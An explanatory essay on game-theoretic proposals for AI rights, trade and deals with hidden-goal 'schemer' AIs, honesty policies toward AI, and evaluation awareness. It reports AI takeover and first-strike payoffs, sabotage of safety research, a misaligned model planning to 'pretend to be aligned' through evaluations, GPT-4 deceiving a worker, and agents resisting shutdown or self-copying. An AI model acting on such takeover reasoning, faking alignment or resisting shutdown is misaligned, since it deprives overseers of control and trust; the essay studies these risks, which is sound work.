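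Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help either. If it already expects people to delete it, no fine or prison sentence can make its position worse.

The prisoner's dilemma may not be the right model. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking first gives an advantage, as it did in Schelling's and Jervis's examples, but they acknowledge that one could instead model the situation as a stag hunt, in which case reassurance might be enough. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to resolve. Its difficulty is a good reason to prepare for it, but isn't evidence that people and AI systems will end up in one.

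### A right not to be switched off

One possible remedy is a law against deleting an AI system or changing its goals without its consent. Its owner could still make it work almost entirely for human purposes, which Salib and Goldstein call exploiting it. Suppose that when an AI submits to exploitation, the law raises its payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers people's payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then gets more by submitting than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people still get more by exploiting it than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

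The result is peace, but people would be in danger if they became kinder and left the AI alone. It would then get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace.

The peace is also fragile because it depends on how much a one-sided attack is worth. The AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000 points, and people will prefer exploiting it only if they get more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 points to share. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 points instead of 5,000, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no version of this right could keep the peace.

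Salib and Goldstein also object that the AI wouldn't believe the promise. Whatever the AI gains from the right, people lose, so they would be tempted to repeal it. They would be more tempted if they expected AI systems to become stronger, because they may prefer to fight while they still have the advantage. An AI that can anticipate betrayal would expect this and might attack first.

*Against Coercion* (2026) relies more on security. It proposes that an AI system should own the computers it needs and its "weights", the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. People would extend such rights gradually as both sides showed that they could be trusted. It argues that a violent takeover would be an inefficient strategy for an AI whose existence was secure. But in Salib and Goldstein's game, fear is only part of the AI's motive. Even if it were certain that people would leave it alone,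 it would still gain 2,000 points by attacking them.

### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein want to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because the winner of a war could abolish the courts. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. The AI might then make another such deal.

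In their model, each exchange earns each side 3 points. After 1,667 exchanges, each has made 5,001 points, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack. As with the buyer and seller of labelled data, keeping each contract small limits what either side can gain by cheating on it. Here, the prospect of future contracts also gives each side a reason not to start a war.

The model leaves out discounting. If the two sides discount future payoffs too heavily, no number of exchanges is enough, so Salib and Goldstein aren't quite right that including discounting would generally just mean more exchanges. If a payoff one exchange away has a weight of w, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − w), which is at least 5,000 only if w is at least 0.9994. If both sides are patient and discount the future only because their relationship might collapse, the chance of a collapse must be below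 about 20% a year with one exchange a day, or below about 0.7% a year with one a month.

The figures are only schematic, and larger gains from trade would make this condition easier to meet. But the model keeps the prize for attacking fixed at 5,000. If trade makes people and AI systems richer, an attacker will have more to seize.

Trade doesn't remove the need for trust, either. Once it is worth more than an attack, the two sides are in a stag hunt, and each still has to judge whether the other will hold back. Let V be the value of continued trade and p the probability that the other side won't attack. Trading is worth pV on average, and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading is the better choice if

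p ≥ 1,000/(V − 4,000).

| Value of continued trade | How sure each side must be that the other won't attack |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 5,100 | 91% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

So at 1,667 exchanges, a slight doubt is enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein argue that standard ways of choosing between equilibria favour trade in their model because it has a much higher payoff. One of these, risk dominance, here favours whichever choice is better when the other side is equally likely to attack or hold back. It favours trade only if trade is worth more than 6,000, the value of 2,000 exchanges.

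Another suggested benefit of giving AI systems legal rights is that doing so could show what people intend, even if the payoffs stayed the same. A public change in the law that required people to give something up would give an AI system better grounds for trust than a friendly message. This seems to be one of the stronger parts of the argument for such rights, because it doesn't depend on the exact payoffs.

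Salib and Goldstein cite human history as evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but the people involved couldn't copy themselves or do without the other side's labour.

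### What people would have to sell

An AI system that was better than people at everything might still hire them, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers, but that would take computing power it could otherwise use to find primes. If it can find more primes by hiring a person to do the maintenance, it gains from the trade.

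Cooperation between people and an AI works only if the AI isn't short of something that people also need. People can live without advanced computer chips, so an AI that needs more chips can keep people around. But people need energy to survive, and Salib and Goldstein write that an AI that needed more energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

A war would also destroy things that both sides want. Suppose it would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each would expect 40% from fighting, so any split that gave both sides more than 40% would be better than war. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it would expect 72% and people would expect 8%. Both could still gain by avoiding war, but people would have to accept a much smaller share. Peace through trade may therefore let people survive but leave them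 with little control.

### Does the system have interests?

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on how an AI system behaves, not on whether it is conscious. They argue that if a system consistently pursues a goal, contracts can change what it does, as they can for a corporation. This is their answer to the objection that software has no interests, so there is nobody to bargain with. Ward and colleagues similarly define belief and intention in terms of behaviour.

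The answer works for a system with stable goals, but a language model may not have them. It might ask for payment in one conversation and turn it down in the next. It is also unclear who the other party to the contract would be: the weights, one running copy with its own instructions, or a larger system of many copies. Salib and Goldstein think that copies with identical goals could count as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but agents can work on a shared project without being bound by each other's promises.

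Present AI systems may not need rights. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) judge that today's language models don't meet the leading criteria for being persons. They ask what the law should do if somebody builds a system that does, though they don't advocate building one.

### Holding a system to its bargains

Rights may also make an AI system easier to punish, because it could lose its property and profitable contracts. A system that owns nothing and expects to be deleted has nothing to lose. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems keep these rights only if the systems did not use their wealth to become more dangerous to people.

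But wealth is also a source of power. An AI could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or research to make itself more capable. For this reason Salib and Goldstein wouldn't give AI systems every right that people have. They think that three in particular would make people less safe:

- A right to self-improvement could suddenly change the balance of power and give people a reason to strike before it did.
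- A right to privacy would make it harder for people to judge what a system could do, and wars are more likely when each side is unsure of the other's strength.
- A right to reproduce could let AI systems outnumber people very quickly, since copying software is so easy.

Salib and Goldstein argue that where rights for AI systems make a difference, they are more likely to prevent a conflict than to cause one. Rights won't restrain a system powerful enough to defeat people at little loss to itself, and people can already control a weak one. The hard case is a system that lacks only money to become dangerous. They reply that such a system was never really under control, since it could also get resources by persuading people to help it or by copying itself across the internet. That may be true, but a legal bank account would surely make it easier for the system to get resources.

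### What happens to the off-switch?

If people bind themselves not to destroy an AI system, they may lose their last defence against it. Alexander and Simon report that Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have all raised this worry about AI rights. In response, Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system and saves its weights and current state so that somebody can restart it later, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. They argue that American law could allow a mandatory off-switch, with regular safety reviews, on grounds similar to those for quarantine and detention before trial, which the law already allows even though people have a right to life.

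They also argue that rights could make the off switch easier to use, despite adding paperwork. A system that expected a fair review might let people suspend it, while one that expected deletion might resist.

For an AI system, suspension is better than deletion only if it expects someone to switch it back on, which it won't if it thinks the review is a formality. A long suspension could also make it miss the deadline for a goal. An off-switch that suspends a system pending review therefore helps most when the system already trusts the reviewers.

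The kind of legal personhood an AI receives also matters. Alexander and Simon point out that a government can dissolve a corporation at its discretion, so an AI with only a corporation's rights would pose no off-switch problem. That may reassure people, but it weakens the AI's security, which was part of the reason for giving it rights. The more easily people can back out of the bargain, the less it does to prevent an attack by an AI that expects them to.

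### Paying a system to reveal itself

People may not have to settle the legal status of AI systems before making smaller deals with them. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny and colleagues, Redwood Research, June 2025) proposes deals with misaligned systems that hide their goals but are too weak to take over.

One example is an imaginary AI in 2028 that does most of a company's programming. It usually does what people ask because it expects to be caught if it doesn't, but it quietly sabotages safety research that might expose it. The company never finds out that the system is misaligned, so it releases a more capable successor that takes over. The first system gains little from this, since its successor may have quite different goals.

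Under the proposed deal, the company would donate money to a foundation that represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would show how it was misaligned, stop its sabotage and report any security flaws it knew about. The foundation is necessary because an AI can't enforce a contract itself. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word. The AI could then spend the money on anything harmless.

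Whether the AI should accept depends on its alternatives. Suppose taking over the world would be worth 100 points to it, the payment is worth 10, and accepting means giving up any chance of a takeover. If a takeover attempt has a 1% chance of success, the AI should accept if it thinks the company is more than 10% likely to pay. If the attempt has a 30% chance, even a payment the AI was certain to receive wouldn't be enough.

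An AI that wants something modest is much easier to satisfy. If it valued the payment at 90 points and had a 30% chance of takeover, it should accept the deal as long as it thought the company was more than one third likely to pay. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thought the case for offering deals was extremely strong because some schemers may have such modest wants.

Stastny and colleagues see credibility as the central difficulty in making deals with AI systems. A company can make up for some of the AI's doubt by offering more, but an implausibly generous offer looks like a trick. Negotiating is also riskier for the AI than for people. If it admits to being misaligned and the talks fail, the company remembers the admission, while the AI by default forgets the conversation. Other copies of the AI won't know about the deal either, unless the company tells them or trains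 them on documents about it.

Short deals require less trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and verify soon over ones that rely on people's long-term promises. For example, a company could provide computing time as soon as its engineers confirmed a security flaw that an AI had reported. But quick deals can't cover commitments that take a long time to fulfill, such as an AI's promise not to sabotage research over the next year.

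Payment also makes a confession harder to interpret. Suppose 10 out of 100 systems are schemers, and all 10 accept an offer to confess for money, as do 18 of the other 90. Only 10 of the 28 confessions, or about 36%, would be true. The same commenter suggested paying something for an admission and more for convincing evidence, which seems wise because a working demonstration of sabotage is much harder to fake than a statement of guilt.

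### Honesty towards a system that people test by lying

Developers routinely deceive AI systems for good reasons. They may stage a chance to steal data or seize power to see whether a system takes it, or convince a system that it works for a different company to learn how it behaves there. A system with this information has good reason to doubt any offer it receives. If a company made 99 fake offers in experiments for every real one, and the system couldn't tell them apart, it should give each offer a 1% chance of being real.

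Lukas Finnveden's answer, in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, isn't to stop all such tests. He suggests three policies, which a company could also combine:

- It never lies to its AI systems about deals, and never stages situations that closely resemble real offers.
- It chooses a particular string of text and never lies to a system in any conversation that contains it.
- It promises to compensate a system that suffers some loss by helping people, especially if they had deceived it.

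Finnveden thinks people can keep most of the value of deception while being open about using it. A developer might tell a system that some of what it has learned about dangerous technology or the company's security is false, without specifying which parts. The system then doesn't know which parts to believe, but nobody has misled it about whether it can rely on the information.

Experiments on how systems behave in strange situations are harder to reconcile with trust. The first policy prohibits one class of experiment, so researchers would learn less about how systems respond to offers. The second restricts researchers less, since it allows any experiment as long as the special string is absent, but it depends on a system knowing the correct string and believing that nobody has misused it.

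Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) describes how such a policy would work at an imaginary company called MAGMA. The company would use a pair of tags to mark statements that its AI systems could rely on. Only a few administrators could use the tags, and the company would filter the tags out of anything a user typed. An official would check every use and publish a report each quarter. The company would also keep the weights of all the systems it had released, and records of the tests in which it had deceived them, so it could compensate them later.

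The tags need to stay rare and be kept off false statements. A system that expected ten genuine tagged offers for every fake one could be 91% confident that any given tagged offer was genuine. The draft makes an exception for systems that must withstand any possible input when the company can't filter out the tags. The company could test those systems with false tagged statements, but would first have to train them not to treat the tags as a sign of truth.

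Forethought presents the draft as a rough research note, so it commits no real developer to anything. The draft doesn't say how firmly each part would bind the company or how the company could change the policy, though it recommends that any real policy specify both. Without those details, much of the policy is a promise rather than a commitment. Public reports and whistleblower protection would make a breach more damaging to the company's reputation, but they would add no other penalty. A reader of *Being honest with AIs* similarly wrote that he couldn't lend any of his friends a million dollars on good faith alone, and that when the stakes are high enough, "you need a contract with real bite to it".

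According to the same discussion, if an AI gave up an 80% chance of taking over the world, no company could pay it anything comparable. Compensation is more realistic for weaker systems, which have less to give up.

An AI also can't easily confirm that the policy is real, because its developer chose the text it learned from. Forethought hopes that years of public argument about a policy would be hard to fake. That is a reason to adopt a policy before anybody needs it.

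### What a model's suspicion of a test can show

A system that expects people to deceive it may treat real situations as tests, or behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic produced a misaligned version of Claude. The model wrote that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations. This shows that a model can plan such concealment, but not how often ordinary models do, because the researchers built this one to have unwanted goals.

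Even occasional suspicion can make a test misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes a situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of its tests, the measured rate is 5.5%. If it suspects 90% of them, the rate falls to 1.9%, though the model would behave no better in real use.

Researchers can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but they can't tell from that count alone how much to trust the test results. A model may write that it suspects a test and then act as it would have anyway, or it may change its behaviour without mentioning any suspicion. It may also have learned to remark on artificial details just as it learned other phrases.

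Ward and colleagues' method offers a better check. Evaluators could run the same task twice, once with obviously artificial details and once with realistic ones. They could also tell the model that the situation is real, but if it isn't, they would be lying, and they may later need the model to believe the same statement when it is true.

AI models are sometimes right to suspect that they are being tested, because they face many tests. This suspicion becomes dangerous when it is wrong. For example, a model that mistakes a real computer network for a practice one may attack it without intending to harm people.

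### How people and machines treat each other

AI systems have some reason to doubt people's goodwill. In experiments published in 2021, Karpus and colleagues found that people readily exploited cooperative machine partners. If people feel free to take advantage of machines, an AI would be right to rely more on contracts it can enforce, which Salib and Goldstein propose, than on people's goodwill.

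AI systems have deceived people too. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 before its release, the model had to hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA. When the person asked why it needed help, it falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. Salib and Goldstein also recount that Cicero, the Diplomacy program, formed alliances with people and then broke them.

Both machines were pursuing goals that people had set for them, so neither case shows that AI systems are hostile to people. But both cases show that someone who relies on what a machine tells them can be let down, whatever the reason. People and AI systems can each point to a record like this, so each can easily expect betrayal from the other.

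### When a wary system is safer

A wary AI system can be much safer for its users than a trusting one. Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers receives a message, apparently from its developer, offering it computing time if it turns off the security logs. A trusting agent might accept, while a wary one would ask for proof or refer the message to a person, which would do little harm if the message were genuine. Finnveden recommends making models aware that users aren't necessarily trustworthy, which protects both the model and the people who depend on it.

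An AI agent that can anticipate betrayal becomes dangerous if it doubts a genuine order to shut down. It might keep running, hide what it was doing or copy itself to another computer. Any of these would make people more suspicious of the agent and more likely to attack it, just as countries in an arms race build weapons because they expect the others to.

How an AI system acts on suspicion matters most. Stopping work to ask a person usually does little harm and is easy to reverse. Concealment and resistance are more harmful and harder to reverse, and they look the same whether the system is frightened or hostile. People can contain a weak system that resists them, but a more capable one may be able to choose between cooperating and fighting, and its choice can depend on how it expects people to behave.

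More accurate forecasts help only if people are trustworthy. An AI that correctly predicts its developer will break a promise has more reason to resist than one that correctly predicts the promise will be kept. Developers therefore can't make a capable system safe just by improving its ability to anticipate betrayal; they also have to avoid giving it good reason to expect betrayal.

Evaluators can test directly for the dangerous kind of wariness by giving a system an instruction it has some reason to doubt. They can then watch whether it pauses and asks openly, or pretends to comply while secretly continuing what it was doing. The test should include real shutdown orders as well as forged ones, because questioning every order may make a system as hard to stop as it is to fool.
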